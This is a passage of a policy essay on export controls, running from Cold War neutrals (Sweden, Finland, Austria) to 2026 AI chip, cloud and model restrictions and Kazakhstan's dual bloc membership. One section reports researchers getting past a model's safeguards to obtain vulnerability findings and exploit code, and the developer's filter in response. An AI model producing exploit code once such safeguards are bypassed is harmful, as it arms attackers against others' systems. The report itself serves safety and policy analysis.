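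Sweden was an obvious target because of the Datasaab affair. The Swedish company Stansaab had delivered an air traffic control system to the Soviet Union, supposedly in breach of American export rules, according to *Datasaabaffären och amerikansk exportkontrollpolitik* (2024), a student paper from Lund University. Blame also fell on the government. In November 1981 the Swedish business magazine Veckans Affärer ran an article whose headline is translated in a CIA file as "Government Broke U.S. Technology Pact".

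By 1984 the Swedish government had promised that companies would not re-export classified American technology. A defence ministry agency, FMV, checked whether they "voluntarily" complied, and American officials accepted licence applications only if FMV had approved them first. A Swedish company that refused to take part would lose its American supplies. Mörth and Sundelius (1993), in *Dealing with a High Technology Vulnerability Trap*, call this kind of relationship "adversarial interdependence".

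Sweden still did not get the easiest access. Rathkolb (2006) writes in *Austria*, citing a newspaper report, that Sweden already had "preferential treatment" in 1987. But Finnish diplomatic files record Swedish complaints in 1988 about being worse off than Finland and Switzerland, and Stankövsky still lists Sweden among the countries without full licensing privileges in March 1990. The newspaper may have meant a lesser privilege.

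### How section 5(k) worked

In January 1985 Reagan ordered the Defense Department to review all sales of commercial technology to selected "gray area" countries, including Austria, Finland, Sweden and Switzerland. That July Congress gave these countries a way to avoid the delays these reviews caused by amending section 5(k) of the Export Administration Act, the main American law on dual-use exports.

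The U.S. Congress's *Export Administration Amendments Act of 1985* explicitly extended the existing statutory section on negotiations with other countries to those outside CoCom, and added a reward. If talks with a country produced an agreement on export restrictions "comparable in practice" to CoCom's, the commerce secretary was legally bound by the words "shall treat" to handle exports to that country in the same way as exports to CoCom members. American officials still decided whether a country's controls were comparable.

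*The Export Administration Amendments Act of 1985*, a law-firm memorandum by McKenzie, describes the benefits a country stood to gain. The United States would no longer require an individual licence for the less sensitive controlled goods, meaning those that a CoCom member could sell to a communist country without the committee's prior approval. For other goods, a licence would take effect automatically 15 working days after the application unless officials refused it or asked for more time. A request for more time extended the limit to 30 working days. These privileges soon became known as "Gold Card" status.

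Congress required a country to reach an agreement on controls and to make those controls work in practice. The country did not have to join CoCom, declare its support for the West or cut its other ties with Moscow. Under a related rule in the act, as compiled by U.S. Congress (2010), putting goods on a control list was not alone credible evidence of effective control. A neutral government could therefore qualify through its customs checks and licensing, and describe them at home as its own trade policy.

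The benefits grew in July 1989, when the Commerce Department stopped requiring individual licences for most controlled goods going to CoCom countries, Switzerland and Finland. Supercomputers still needed individual licences. Stankövsky adds that companies no longer needed American permission to re-export goods to those countries either. Without joining CoCom, Switzerland and Finland thus got relief from re-export controls that its members had resented for years.

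### Finland's exchange of letters

Finland had more to fear from Moscow than the other neutrals because it had a long border with the Soviet Union and had narrowly avoided occupation in the Second World War. In 1981 it was also the fifth-largest exporter of high technology to the Soviet Union, and Nokia was probably the leading Western supplier of telecommunications equipment to the Soviets.

From the early Cold War onward, the Finnish government quietly prevented re-exports of strategic Western goods. Companies needed its permission to trade with the Soviet Union, and the central bank handled the payments, so officials could stop a sale without mentioning CoCom. But the government refused to block sales of Finnish-made tankers and copper, even when these were on CoCom's lists.

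In March 1984 Perle linked the Finnish army's order of night sights for anti-tank missiles to Finland's re-exports, and asked for a monitoring system like Sweden's. The Finns tightened their customs rules and added military electronics to their list of controlled arms exports. Yet American officials repeatedly told them that there had been no substantial leakage through Finland in the mid-1980s. Jensen-Eriksen suggests that Washington pressed them anyway to keep its allies in line, to block a route that Soviet buyers might use later, and to encourage other neutrals to follow.

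The worst dispute was over two small research submarines. In 1983 Soviet officials asked the Finnish company Rauma-Repola to build craft that could dive to six kilometres. The company told the CIA and, by its own account, met its officers about a dozen times between 1984 and 1986. At first the Americans raised no objection, apparently because they doubted the cheap steel hull would survive the pressure, but in February 1986 they decided the project might work. The Soviet navy could use such craft to cut cables or remove the underwater sensors that tracked its submarines.

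The US government froze export licences for goods going to Finland. Rauma-Repola's chief executive later said that CIA officers had told the company that firms which had ignored their recommendations had gone bankrupt. Vice President George Bush wrote to the Finnish president, Mauno Koivisto, that the contract threatened "global security". Koivisto replied that he would keep embargoed Western technology from reaching the Soviet bloc, but would not break a private company's contract or forbid the sale of Finnish technology.

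In June 1987 the two sides settled the matter through an exchange of letters and agreed minutes. Rauma-Repola could deliver the two submarines late and with reduced performance, but could not accept further orders. The Confederation of Finnish Industries, a business association, would screen export applications and warn the US embassy early about sales of technology at CoCom's level, including technology made in Finland. For Finnish products, the government formally promised only "information and consultations". A senior Finnish diplomat admitted beforehand that the arrangement would not be legally binding but would in practice have the "same significance" as one that was.

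In return Finland got section 5(k) status, the second non-member to receive it after Switzerland. It kept its Soviet market, and Nokia's sales of telephone exchanges there grew strongly during the decade. It also remained publicly neutral, and in 1989 its foreign ministry denied that Finland had any official tie to CoCom. In 1991 the Finnish Supreme Court cleared two businessmen of treason for selling Western computer equipment to the Soviet Union, because Finland had never committed itself to CoCom's rules. They still had to pay fines under Finnish export law.

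The cost fell mainly on Rauma-Repola, whose chief executive thought that deep-sea technology could have become a major business.

### Austria's change of law

Austria had also cooperated for decades. American committees were already screening its trade in 1948, and from 1954 the trade ministry certified that importers had promised not to re-export controlled American goods without permission. But the certificate had no basis in Austrian law, so if an importer broke the promise, the authorities could inform Washington but could not punish the company.

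In autumn 1982 Perle and another Pentagon official publicly named Austria as a gateway for strategic technology. The Austrian government had particular reason to worry because its struggling state steel company, VOEST, was setting up a chip factory with an American partner, and the US government attached strict conditions to the export licences for the technology. Austria also risked losing its place among the countries to which American firms could send many shipments under a single licence.

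Austria changed its foreign trade law in January 1985. Exporters needed a permit for computers, and anyone who broke the conditions of an import certificate faced a fine or up to two years in prison. A company that sold a controlled machine within Austria had to pass the obligation on to the buyer. But the government would not formally adopt CoCom's list, and Chancellor Fred Sinowatz had rejected demands for a ban on exporting Austrian-made technology. The new rules named no country or bloc, so in principle officials could have used them to stop Soviet goods from going west.

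This was politically convenient but hard to administer. The law covered imported equipment but did not make clear whether an Austrian company could export products made with that equipment. Officials could have banned all such exports, which would have been stricter than CoCom, but Stankövsky writes that in practice they consulted CoCom's lists.

Washington then asked for more. In April 1987 Reagan told the Austrian ambassador that the huge volume of goods passing through Austria made it a target for smugglers. His briefing notes, quoted by Rathkolb, credited Austrian officials with having "bent the rules" to stop one diversion in transit in 1985. The same approach failed in 1986, when much of a large shipment of computer equipment reached Eastern Europe. In July 1987 the two governments recorded detailed terms in a 12-page memorandum that neither signed. From the start of 1988 Austrian law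 included a list of goods matching CoCom's, required permits to export them to any country, and covered goods in transit.

Austria made a more public concession than Finland and received less in return. It got faster licensing, but by March 1990 it still lacked section 5(k) status. Stankövsky found that the controls had not harmed Austrian exports to the East, but high technology made up less than 4% of those exports in 1986, so the controls had little to affect.

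### India's place outside the European pattern

India was openly non-aligned, yet according to Marks, the US Commerce Department put it in the same export-control group as Japan and NATO's European members. The department added China in 1983, after the State Department called it a "friendly, non-aligned country". Even a communist state could therefore get better terms without joining an American alliance, though officials still examined sensitive sales to China case by case.

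### Would a demand about membership have failed?

Sweden and Switzerland come closest to a direct test. Both refused to join CoCom, but within about two years both had agreed to restrict much of what its members restricted. Finland did much the same on a smaller scale. Its foreign ministry turned down suggestions from Denmark and West Germany for intergovernmental treaties or arrangements, but in 1987 it accepted an exchange of letters with the United States.

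The comparison suggests that demands about conduct work better than demands for membership, but it is not a fair one, because the United States withheld goods to get neutral states to adopt export controls and never applied the same pressure to make one join CoCom. Under that pressure, the Swedish government might have given in on membership too, but Finland probably could not have, because open membership might have provoked the Soviet Union.

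Demands about conduct also failed when they went too far. Finnish and Austrian leaders were much more willing to guard American technology than to restrict their own. Finland accepted limits on its submarines only after a licence freeze and more than a year of argument. A rule about re-exporting Nvidia chips resembles the easier request, while a limit on machines made by a partner's own companies resembles the harder one.

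The neutrals were also willing partners in many ways. A British official suspected that the Swiss were "genuinely anxious not to help the Russians", and most owners and managers of Finnish companies were strongly anti-communist. Finland also wanted closer ties with Western Europe, and its agreement with Washington helped it build them. By contrast, a government that sees China mainly as a customer or a source of investment has less reason to police its own exporters.

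A government's agreement does not prove that less technology leaked. The Finnish security police thought in 1979 that "substantial amounts" of embargoed technology were passing through the country, but a few years later American officials saw no serious problem there. The difference may reflect better enforcement, different information or a wish to be polite. There is no reliable count of diversions before and after any of these agreements.

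The sample is small and depends largely on which archives are open. Much of the Finnish story comes from recently declassified files, and many other collections are still closed. Quiet refusals may also have left fewer records than quiet bargains, so historians could miss them even after the files open. Nearly all the detailed evidence concerns small, rich European democracies that depended heavily on American technology.

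Washington did not make a neutral state leave a Moscow-led organisation in any of these cases. That would have been the closest parallel to asking Kazakhstan to leave WAICO. Leaving could be harder than declining to join, because the other power would take it as a rebuff, or easier, if the organisation had not yet given its members much.

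## Whether exclusive blocs slow the spread of AI

Historians have no reliable count of what reached the Soviet bloc through neutral states. There are estimates for AI chips, and they suggest that a bloc's ability to withhold technology varies greatly across the layers of the AI stack. A bloc can withhold large machines that few companies make, but it has much more trouble withholding chips and can do almost nothing about a model that people have already downloaded.

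### Chipmaking tools

The machines that make advanced chips are the easiest part of the AI supply chain to withhold, because they are bulky and the few companies that make the best ones are in countries that cooperate with Washington, chiefly the Netherlands and Japan. Chinese firms have stockpiled equipment and designed their own chips, but they cannot produce nearly enough. *Geopolitics of AI*, from the American research group Epoch AI, puts Huawei's output of AI computing power in 2026 at less than 4% of Nvidia's. That share could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory chips. The group's older analysis, *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, adds that Chinese chips tended to have many defects and were spread across various developers, which made the largest training runs much harder, though not impossible.

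This is the best evidence that a coalition can slow a rival. But slowing a rival this way takes only a few supplier countries acting together, so it gives Washington no reason to care whether Kazakhstan belongs to WAICO.

### Smuggled chips

Finished chips are small and valuable, and they pass through many hands between the factory and the data centre. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought China the equivalent of about 660,000 H100s, roughly a third of the country's AI computing power. (The H100 is an Nvidia data-centre chip that analysts use as a standard unit of computing power.) The estimate's 90% range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

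The researchers estimated the figure in two ways. On the export side, they added up publicly alleged cases, worth about 282,000 H100-equivalents, discounted them for false or exaggerated allegations, and scaled the result up to account for undetected smuggling. Their central guess was that a quarter of smuggling is detected, but they considered rates from 10% to 80%, and the same known cases imply eight times as much smuggling at 10% as at 80%. On the Chinese side, they multiplied the number of black-market vendors by the volume each one sold. The two methods gave medians of 530,000 and 700,000.

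Trade statistics offer some independent support. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

Two cases account for most of the known chip smuggling. US prosecutors accuse employees of the American server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware to a front company, which sent much of it on to China. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at its sites. Epoch AI treated the cases as separate. But on 8 December 2026, the Justice Department charged a Chinese national with using his companies to hide that server orders in the Supermicro case were for Megaspeed and customers in China, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026). Prosecutors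 also allege that the smugglers used replica servers to pass US inspections after shipping the real ones. If the cases overlap, the tally of known smuggling is too high by up to 111,000 H100-equivalents.

These routes do not follow bloc lines. Supermicro is American, and Singapore is a founding member of Pax Silica that is not known to have joined WAICO, so the alleged smugglers operated from inside a bloc, as Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg had. Malaysia, which is outside Pax Silica, has been making its own seizures, including one in October reported in Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips*. This suggests that membership is a poor substitute for inspection, though it does not prove that members leak chips at a higher rate than non-members, because Singapore handles an enormous trade in electronics.

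### Rented computing power

A Chinese company that can rent chips in Malaysia does not need to smuggle them. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the Chinese technology policy newsletter ChinaTalk, estimates how much computing power is available to Chinese users from each source.

| Source | H100-equivalents (median) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
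| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.3 million |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Rented in data centres abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |

The total is about 2.8 million, or roughly an eighth of the world's supply. A colleague who estimated it from what Chinese developers need to train and run their models got nearly the same number.

Rented chips are the largest source and the least certain. They are also the newest, because Nvidia's best products can legally go to Southeast Asia. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use them for large training runs, because sending data over long distances causes delays. But The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters dispatch, describes Chinese companies using data centres in countries like Malaysia and Thailand for such training. American rules generally allowed these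 rentals until November 2026, which left the biggest gap in the controls.

### From country tiers to five named countries

The Biden administration tried to cover chips, cloud services and models in a single regulation, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which sorted countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 close allies were in Tier 1 and could buy advanced chips almost freely. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes were in Tier 3 and could buy practically none. All other countries were in Tier 2, and each had a cap on the computing power it could import.

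Cloud companies from Tier 1 could build beyond a Tier 2 country's ceiling with US government approval. According to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025), an approved company had to keep at least 75% of its advanced computing power in Tier 1 and could put no more than 7% in any one Tier 2 country. The rule also required licences to export the weights of certain advanced closed models, but not those of open-weight models.

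The tiers were not based on whether a country had joined a Chinese organisation, and Tier 2 included Israel and Singapore, which later helped found Pax Silica. The ranking still caused offence. In May 2025, the month companies were due to start complying, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule. Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* quotes the department as calling the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic". According to the research firm Kharon, the department also complained that the rule had downgraded dozens of countries to "second-tier status".

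A full replacement took 18 months. The department submitted one for White House review in February 2026 and withdrew it in March, as Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) noted. In the meantime it made piecemeal changes, some looser and some tighter:

- In January 2026 it stopped presuming that it would refuse licences to sell certain chips to China and began judging applications case by case, under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Sales of a product to China could not exceed half of its sales for use in the United States.
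- In May it confirmed that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries still needed licences wherever they operated, according to CM Trade Law's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026).

The Chinese government also restricted imports of Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip designed for China, after the US lifted its export ban on the chip in July 2025.

The new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes two main controls. An exporter now needs a licence for advanced chips if it knows that a data centre anywhere will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country. The threshold is roughly 760 H100s' worth of computing power. Data centres that already serve such customers on that scale have 90 days to get a licence. Exporters also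 need a licence to send the most advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, because of the risk of diversion. The department also formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights.

The department published this rule the day after Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration on guarding sensitive technology. Singapore got no exemption despite being a founder of Pax Silica, but buyers with American headquarters did, subject to reporting. The Nation Thailand's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (2026) therefore predicts that American cloud companies will gain an advantage over other data-centre operators in Thailand. For a government that wants its own computing capacity, the easiest way to get chips may be to let an American company own them.

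### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Closed models are easy to cut off. The difficulty is cutting off only the right people, as the US government discovered in June 2026.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing software flaws. Amazon researchers then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

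After the government learned of their report, it ordered Anthropic on the afternoon of 12 June to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, inside or outside the United States, including the company's foreign employees. The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not screen users by nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

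Anthropic disputed the reason for the order. In tests it described in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same exploit. Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in these findings, but if they are correct, the order did not deny foreigners the particular ability that prompted it.

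On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 was back online the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged harmless requests more often. The company promised the government expanded early access to its most capable models for testing. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), the government had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 models to vetted partners.

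Foreign partners had little warning. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, and that the EU lost it within days. An earlier version, Mythos Preview, had gone to 200 institutions in 15 countries to look for vulnerabilities, according to Al Jazeera's *US export ban on Anthropic's AI models further strains alliances* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before release, yet the order covered its British staff.

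Cameron Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes*, a Brookings commentary, argued that the administration had badly damaged its own plan to export American AI. Kerry was acting commerce secretary in 2013, when Edward Snowden leaked files on American surveillance. President Barack Obama assured Americans that one of the programmes did not apply to US citizens, which alarmed people in other countries. Foreign customers looked for alternatives to American technology, and their distrust outlasted the reforms that followed. Kerry thinks the embargo, ordered in June, repeated the mistake by treating allies as adversaries.

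He also reports that some 46 countries are publicly funding about 135 "sovereign AI" projects. Many of these ambitions predate the order, so the count indicates how receptive governments were to the lesson, not how many learned it in June. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, called the cutoff "another wake-up call". An Emirati official at the Pax Silica summit was more cautious, telling Axios it was "too early to tell" what such decisions would mean for the spread of American technology.

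So far, the evidence of damage is mostly statements by officials rather than cancelled contracts. An 18-day interruption might do little lasting harm if it never happened again, but governments now know that it can happen to partners in good standing.

### Open-weight models and Beijing's draft controls

Developers cannot recall an open-weight model once they release it, and the best open-weight models are close behind the closed ones. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed the best publicly available closed models by about three months on benchmark scores. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. His comparison leaves out the stronger models that American companies have not released. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Epoch AI,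 October 2026) reports a wider gap in hacking ability, of six to seven months.

Washington could still keep these models out of its own market. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that by July, parts of the administration were again pushing for a ban on advanced Chinese models. American companies had been adopting them because they were cheaper than American ones and nearly as good.

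The Chinese government also has doubts about giving the models away. In early July, Reuters reported that the commerce ministry had spent a month talking to companies including Alibaba and ByteDance about limiting foreign access (summarised in Quartz, 2026). Later that month, the Financial Times reported a more specific idea, to stop foreigners from downloading the weights of the most advanced models while letting them use those models online (summarised in TechRepublic, *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology*, 2026).

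A formal draft followed on 16 October. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that it covers 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters. They are part of a list of 40 technologies. The government would ban the export of 14 of these and restrict the export of the other 26. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry called the revision routine and said it was not aimed at any country.

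Under the draft, foreigners could still use a Chinese model through a website, an app or a programming interface, but running a model on servers abroad would fall under the controls if the model contains restricted technology. This would not necessarily end open releases. Within a week, an account linked to state television announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them overseas, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), an article by ChinaTechNews.

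If Beijing adopts the draft, its officials will be able to decide which future models foreigners can keep. If a hospital switches to a Chinese online service because it fears another American cutoff, China could cut it off just as easily. Model weights stored on the hospital's own machines would be safer, at least until they became outdated.

### Know-how

James Lewis, writing for the Washington think tank CEPA, lists decades of American export controls that he thinks backfired. He says the few successes included controls on military jet engine designs, which withheld the knowledge needed to build the parts as well as the parts themselves.

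AI know-how is hard to contain because researchers publish many of their methods and engineers take what they know to their next employer. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) attributes the success of DeepSeek's cheap models to better memory management and synthetic data, which reduced DeepSeek's need for the most advanced chips. Experience of building chips or running very large clusters probably spreads more slowly, because people have to learn much of it on the job. Beijing seems to consider such knowledge worth guarding, since its draft adds to a catalogue of technologies that companies may not freely export.

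### Starving the rival or losing the customers

Supporters of exclusion say it deprives China of resources, while critics say it drives buyers to cheaper Chinese models. Both could be right, because exclusion could limit what China can get and also affect which models other buyers choose.

China is short of computing power. Epoch AI estimates that since 2022 about 72% of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Yet the best Chinese open-weight model is only about three months behind. Bloomfield and Gordon (2026), in *Why U.S. Technology Controls Keep Faltering, and How to Save Them*, point out that American chips helped Chinese developers catch up, which suggests that tighter controls would have held them back further. But Chatham House's account of DeepSeek suggests that developers would have found ways around tighter controls too. It is hard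 to tell how much American chips and efficient methods each mattered, because Chinese companies had both at the same time.

The chip shortage may be hurting China's AI sales more than it is hurting the quality of its models, since serving millions of customers takes many more chips than training one model. China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together. That figure also reflects low prices and free downloads, so it understates how widely people use Chinese models.

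Three past US export restrictions bear on the second claim. When the United States blocked satellite exports to China, including European satellites with American parts, Europeans developed their own components, and foreign manufacturers advertised satellites as free of American arms-export rules. After the United States refused to sell drones to Turkey, Turkish companies built their own and became major competitors. But these buyers did not all turn to the United States' main rival, and the refusals lasted for years. Lewis's encryption example is more encouraging for the United States, because American software companies recovered their lead after the government dropped its export restrictions in 1999.

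Emily Weinstein, a former Commerce Department official, worries about a "Huawei model on steroids", in which poorer countries come to rely on cheap Chinese AI and infrastructure that do not work with American systems. The low price would attract them even if Washington excluded nobody. American companies, which face no exclusion, are also choosing Chinese models because they are cheap. Exclusion probably makes Chinese AI more attractive, especially when it is unpredictable, but nobody has measured by how much.

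The two claims also imply different policies. Withholding chipmaking tools from China, policing servers and licensing cloud access can all pressure Chinese developers without making any country leave WAICO. A membership rule adds little to those controls and risks losing customers who would otherwise have bought from both sides.

### Fewer dangerous models, more untested ones

When denial works, fewer people have access to dangerous capabilities. If open-weight models are six to seven months behind in hacking ability, keeping the best closed models from attackers gives defenders about half a year to find and repair flaws before anyone can download a similar tool. But defenders can use that time only if they have access to the better model. The June order took it away from foreign defenders along with everyone else, although banks and hospitals in many countries run the same software as American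 ones. Chatham House also warns that excluding foreign safety institutes weakens the shared evidence governments would need in a crisis.

When users who are denied one bloc's AI turn to other suppliers, more of them rely on systems that no shared testing scheme covers. The American scheme for reviewing models before release is voluntary, applies to closed models and places no restrictions on open ones after release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Companies take part to stay on good terms with the US government, which gives Chinese developers little reason to join. Outside researchers can test an open-weight model after release without permission, but if they find a serious problem, the developer cannot fix the copies that people already have. By contrast, Anthropic could block the Amazon technique within weeks because every request to Fable 5 passes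 through systems the company controls.

Which effect matters more depends on what the model can do. A six-month delay could be worth losing some customers if the model can break into power grids. Denying access to a model that drafts letters or sorts medical records prevents very little harm and may leave the user with a less carefully tested product. Export officials can treat the two kinds of model differently, but a rule about which organisations a country may join applies to both.

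## How states respond when told to choose

By November 2026, three months after the State Department's draft letter leaked, no government had publicly left either AI coalition. Kazakhstan, apparently the only state in both, had stayed in both. Other governments kept buying American chips while they or their companies tried cheap Chinese models, and few commented on the choice Washington wanted them to make.

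### What hedging means

A state hedges when it keeps useful ties with two rivals, without promising exclusivity to either, so that it has a fallback if one of them fails it. This purpose is part of the definition, so a country whose hospitals use Chinese models because they are cheap is not hedging until its government decides to keep that option open.

Kuik (2026) argues in *Theorizing Hedging* that hedging is the most common behaviour of states that are not great powers when they face uncertainty. In earlier work Kuik called it "neutrality-plus", because the state tries to limit its risks and increase its returns as well as avoid taking sides. According to *Spatiotemporal evolution of hedging effects in Asia-Pacific countries amid Sino-US competition*, the political scientist Amitav Acharya thinks "co-engagement" is a better term than "hedging" for what Southeast Asian governments do.

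Hedging differs from three other policies:

- **Alignment:** the state commits itself to one rival and accepts limits on its dealings with the other.
- **Neutrality:** the state commits itself to neither and stays out of both rivals' organisations, as Sweden and Switzerland stayed out of CoCom. Kazakhstan has joined both coalitions, so it is not neutral in this sense.
- **Self-sufficiency:** the state builds its own technology so that it needs neither rival.

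A government can follow different policies at different layers of the AI stack. Japan, for example, aligns with the United States on advanced chips but allows Chinese models in less sensitive uses.

### A small model of the choice

Suppose a state values access to bloc A at 10 and access to bloc B at 4. If it keeps only A, it gets 10. If it keeps both, it gets 4 from B for certain, and 10 from A unless A expels it, which happens with probability *q*. The expected value of keeping both is therefore

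4 + 10(1 − *q*) = 14 − 10*q*.

This is more than 10 only if *q* is below 4/10, or 40%. In general, the state should keep both if the risk of expulsion is smaller than the value of B divided by the value it would lose in A.

The numbers are invented, but they make it easy to see how different events would change the decision.

| Situation | Value lost if A expels the state | Value of B | Keep both if *q* is below |
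|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 4 | 40% |
| Chinese models become cheaper or better | 10 | 6 | 60% |
| American supply is available only 80% of the time | 8 | 4 | 50% |
| Both of these changes | 8 | 6 | 75% |
| Expulsion costs only half of A's benefits | 5 | 4 | 80% |

In the third row, the supplier sometimes cuts off even loyal customers, as the US government did when it suspended foreign access to Anthropic's models in June. The state loses less by being expelled from a bloc it could not fully rely on.

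Weak enforcement, by contrast, lowers *q* without changing the threshold. If there is a 50% chance that American officials will decide a state has broken the rule, and a 40% chance that they will then expel it, *q* is 20%. At that level, the state in the starting example should keep both.

The last row may be the most realistic. The draft letter threatened exclusion from Pax Silica, but the Commerce Department decides who gets American chips, and so far its decisions have not closely followed membership. Its November licensing rule, for example, covers both Singapore, a founder of Pax Silica, and Indonesia, a founder of WAICO. If a state would lose less than 4 from expulsion, it should keep both memberships even if expulsion were certain. The threat would be much stronger if Washington tied chip licences to Pax Silica membership.

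The model leaves out several things that could change the answer. B is worth more to a state that has lost A, which makes it a kind of insurance and favours keeping both. China might also retaliate against a state that leaves B. However, a government that would be badly hurt by losing A may avoid even a small risk of losing it. The model also assumes the decision is final, whereas a real government can wait to leave B until it receives a formal demand, provided Washington warns it first. Finally, *q* depends partly on other states, since expelling one hedging member is easier than expelling ten.

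*q* also depends on how much Washington needs the state. Simón and Figiaconi (2024) argue in *Better safe than sorry* that great powers accommodate "high-value" hedgers, whose location or capabilities make them important to the rivalry.

### Kazakhstan's two signatures

Kazakhstan's minister for AI, Zhaslan Madiyev, signed the Pax Silica Declaration and the AI Opportunity Statement in Washington on 25 June 2026. On 16 July, Kazakhstan signed WAICO's founding agreement in Shanghai. *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, published in October by RUSI, a London defence think tank, counts 25 Pax Silica members and identifies Kazakhstan as the only country in both groups. However, Kazakhstan Today's *Kazakhstan Becomes Founding Member of Global AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) also lists Qatar, a Pax Silica member, among WAICO's founders. No other account of double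 membership mentions Qatar, so this may be a mistake.

Kazakhstan treated the second signature as important. The day after the signing, President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev called WAICO's creation "a decision of historic significance" and offered to host its first meeting in Astana and a regional office for Central Asia, according to a summary from his office (Akorda, *The Head of State addressed the World Artificial Intelligence Conference*, 2026). The risk-intelligence company RANE (2026) reported that Kazakh and Chinese organisations also signed more than 70 commercial deals worth over $15 billion around the visit.

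Kazakhstan has resources that both sides want. It mined about 40% of the world's uranium in 2025 and supplied 28% of the uranium delivered to American civilian reactors, second only to Canada, according to The Times of Central Asia. It also produces copper, titanium, beryllium and tantalum, and lies on a trade route between China and Europe that avoids Russia. Madiyev said at the Washington signing that the country wanted to be more than a supplier of raw materials. Officials hope for mineral processing and for factories that make battery and semiconductor components, according to the Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Joins the Pax Silica Initiative to Develop AI Infrastructure* (2026).

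The country needs American hardware most. Both of its national supercomputers run on Nvidia chips, and the launch of the first was delayed while the government waited for a US export licence. In June the government signed framework agreements with Firebird, an American data-centre developer that works with Nvidia, for a "Data Center Valley" in the coal-mining city of Ekibastuz. The plan is for 100,000 graphics processors and $10 billion of investment. RUSI reports that construction has begun, and Madiyev hopes to have 186 megawatts of capacity operating in 2027. Much of this is not yet built, so the United States could do more damage by refusing future licences than by switching off existing hardware.

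China's contribution is spread more widely. China borders Kazakhstan and is one of its main trading partners, and Kazakh officials told Chan and Tang that Chinese direct investment reached a record $2.8 billion in 2025. The Chinese company 01.AI helped launch AlemLLM, a national language model. But two other Kazakh-language models, KazLLM and Sherkala, use weights that the American company Meta published, and teachers across the country have licences for OpenAI's products.

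### Kazakhstan's reply to the pressure

Kazakh officials did not respond to the leaked letter. Eurasianet's *US effort to pressure Central Asian states on AI development falling flat* (2026) reports that four days after Reuters published the letter, the Kazakh and Chinese academies of sciences agreed to build an AI platform for scientific research together. The article treats this as a sign that Kazakhstan will not comply. The evidence is weak, because the academies had probably begun negotiating before the letter came out, but the government evidently saw no need to postpone the agreement.

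In *Kazakhstan Navigates Rival U.S. and China AI Frameworks* (Haidar, 2026), the political scientist Zamir Karazhanov said Kazakhstan was unlikely to give up working with China on AI. He thought much would depend on whether Washington made technological alignment a condition of the wider partnership. Kazakhstan would then stand to lose far more than a seat in one coalition.

The latest detailed account of Kazakhstan's position is Alekeyev's opinion piece of 9 November, *Kazakhstan Turns Its Dual AI Partnerships Into Regional Security Agenda* (2026). At that point Washington had not sent the letter, and the Kazakh government had still not commented publicly and was working with both sides. Alekeyev thinks Kazakhstan offers Beijing a committed member for its new institution and offers Washington a platform for promoting American norms, such as the Washington Model, a set of voluntary safety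 rules that six US companies signed at the White House in September.

Kazakhstan can still retreat easily. It has signed the WAICO treaty, but there is no public report that it has ratified it. If the pressure grew, the government could keep its signature, put off ratification for years and tell American officials that it was not substantively engaged. Beijing would notice, but would have no formal withdrawal to object to. Neutral states struck similar quiet bargains with Washington during the Cold War.

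### Mixing suppliers without joining both

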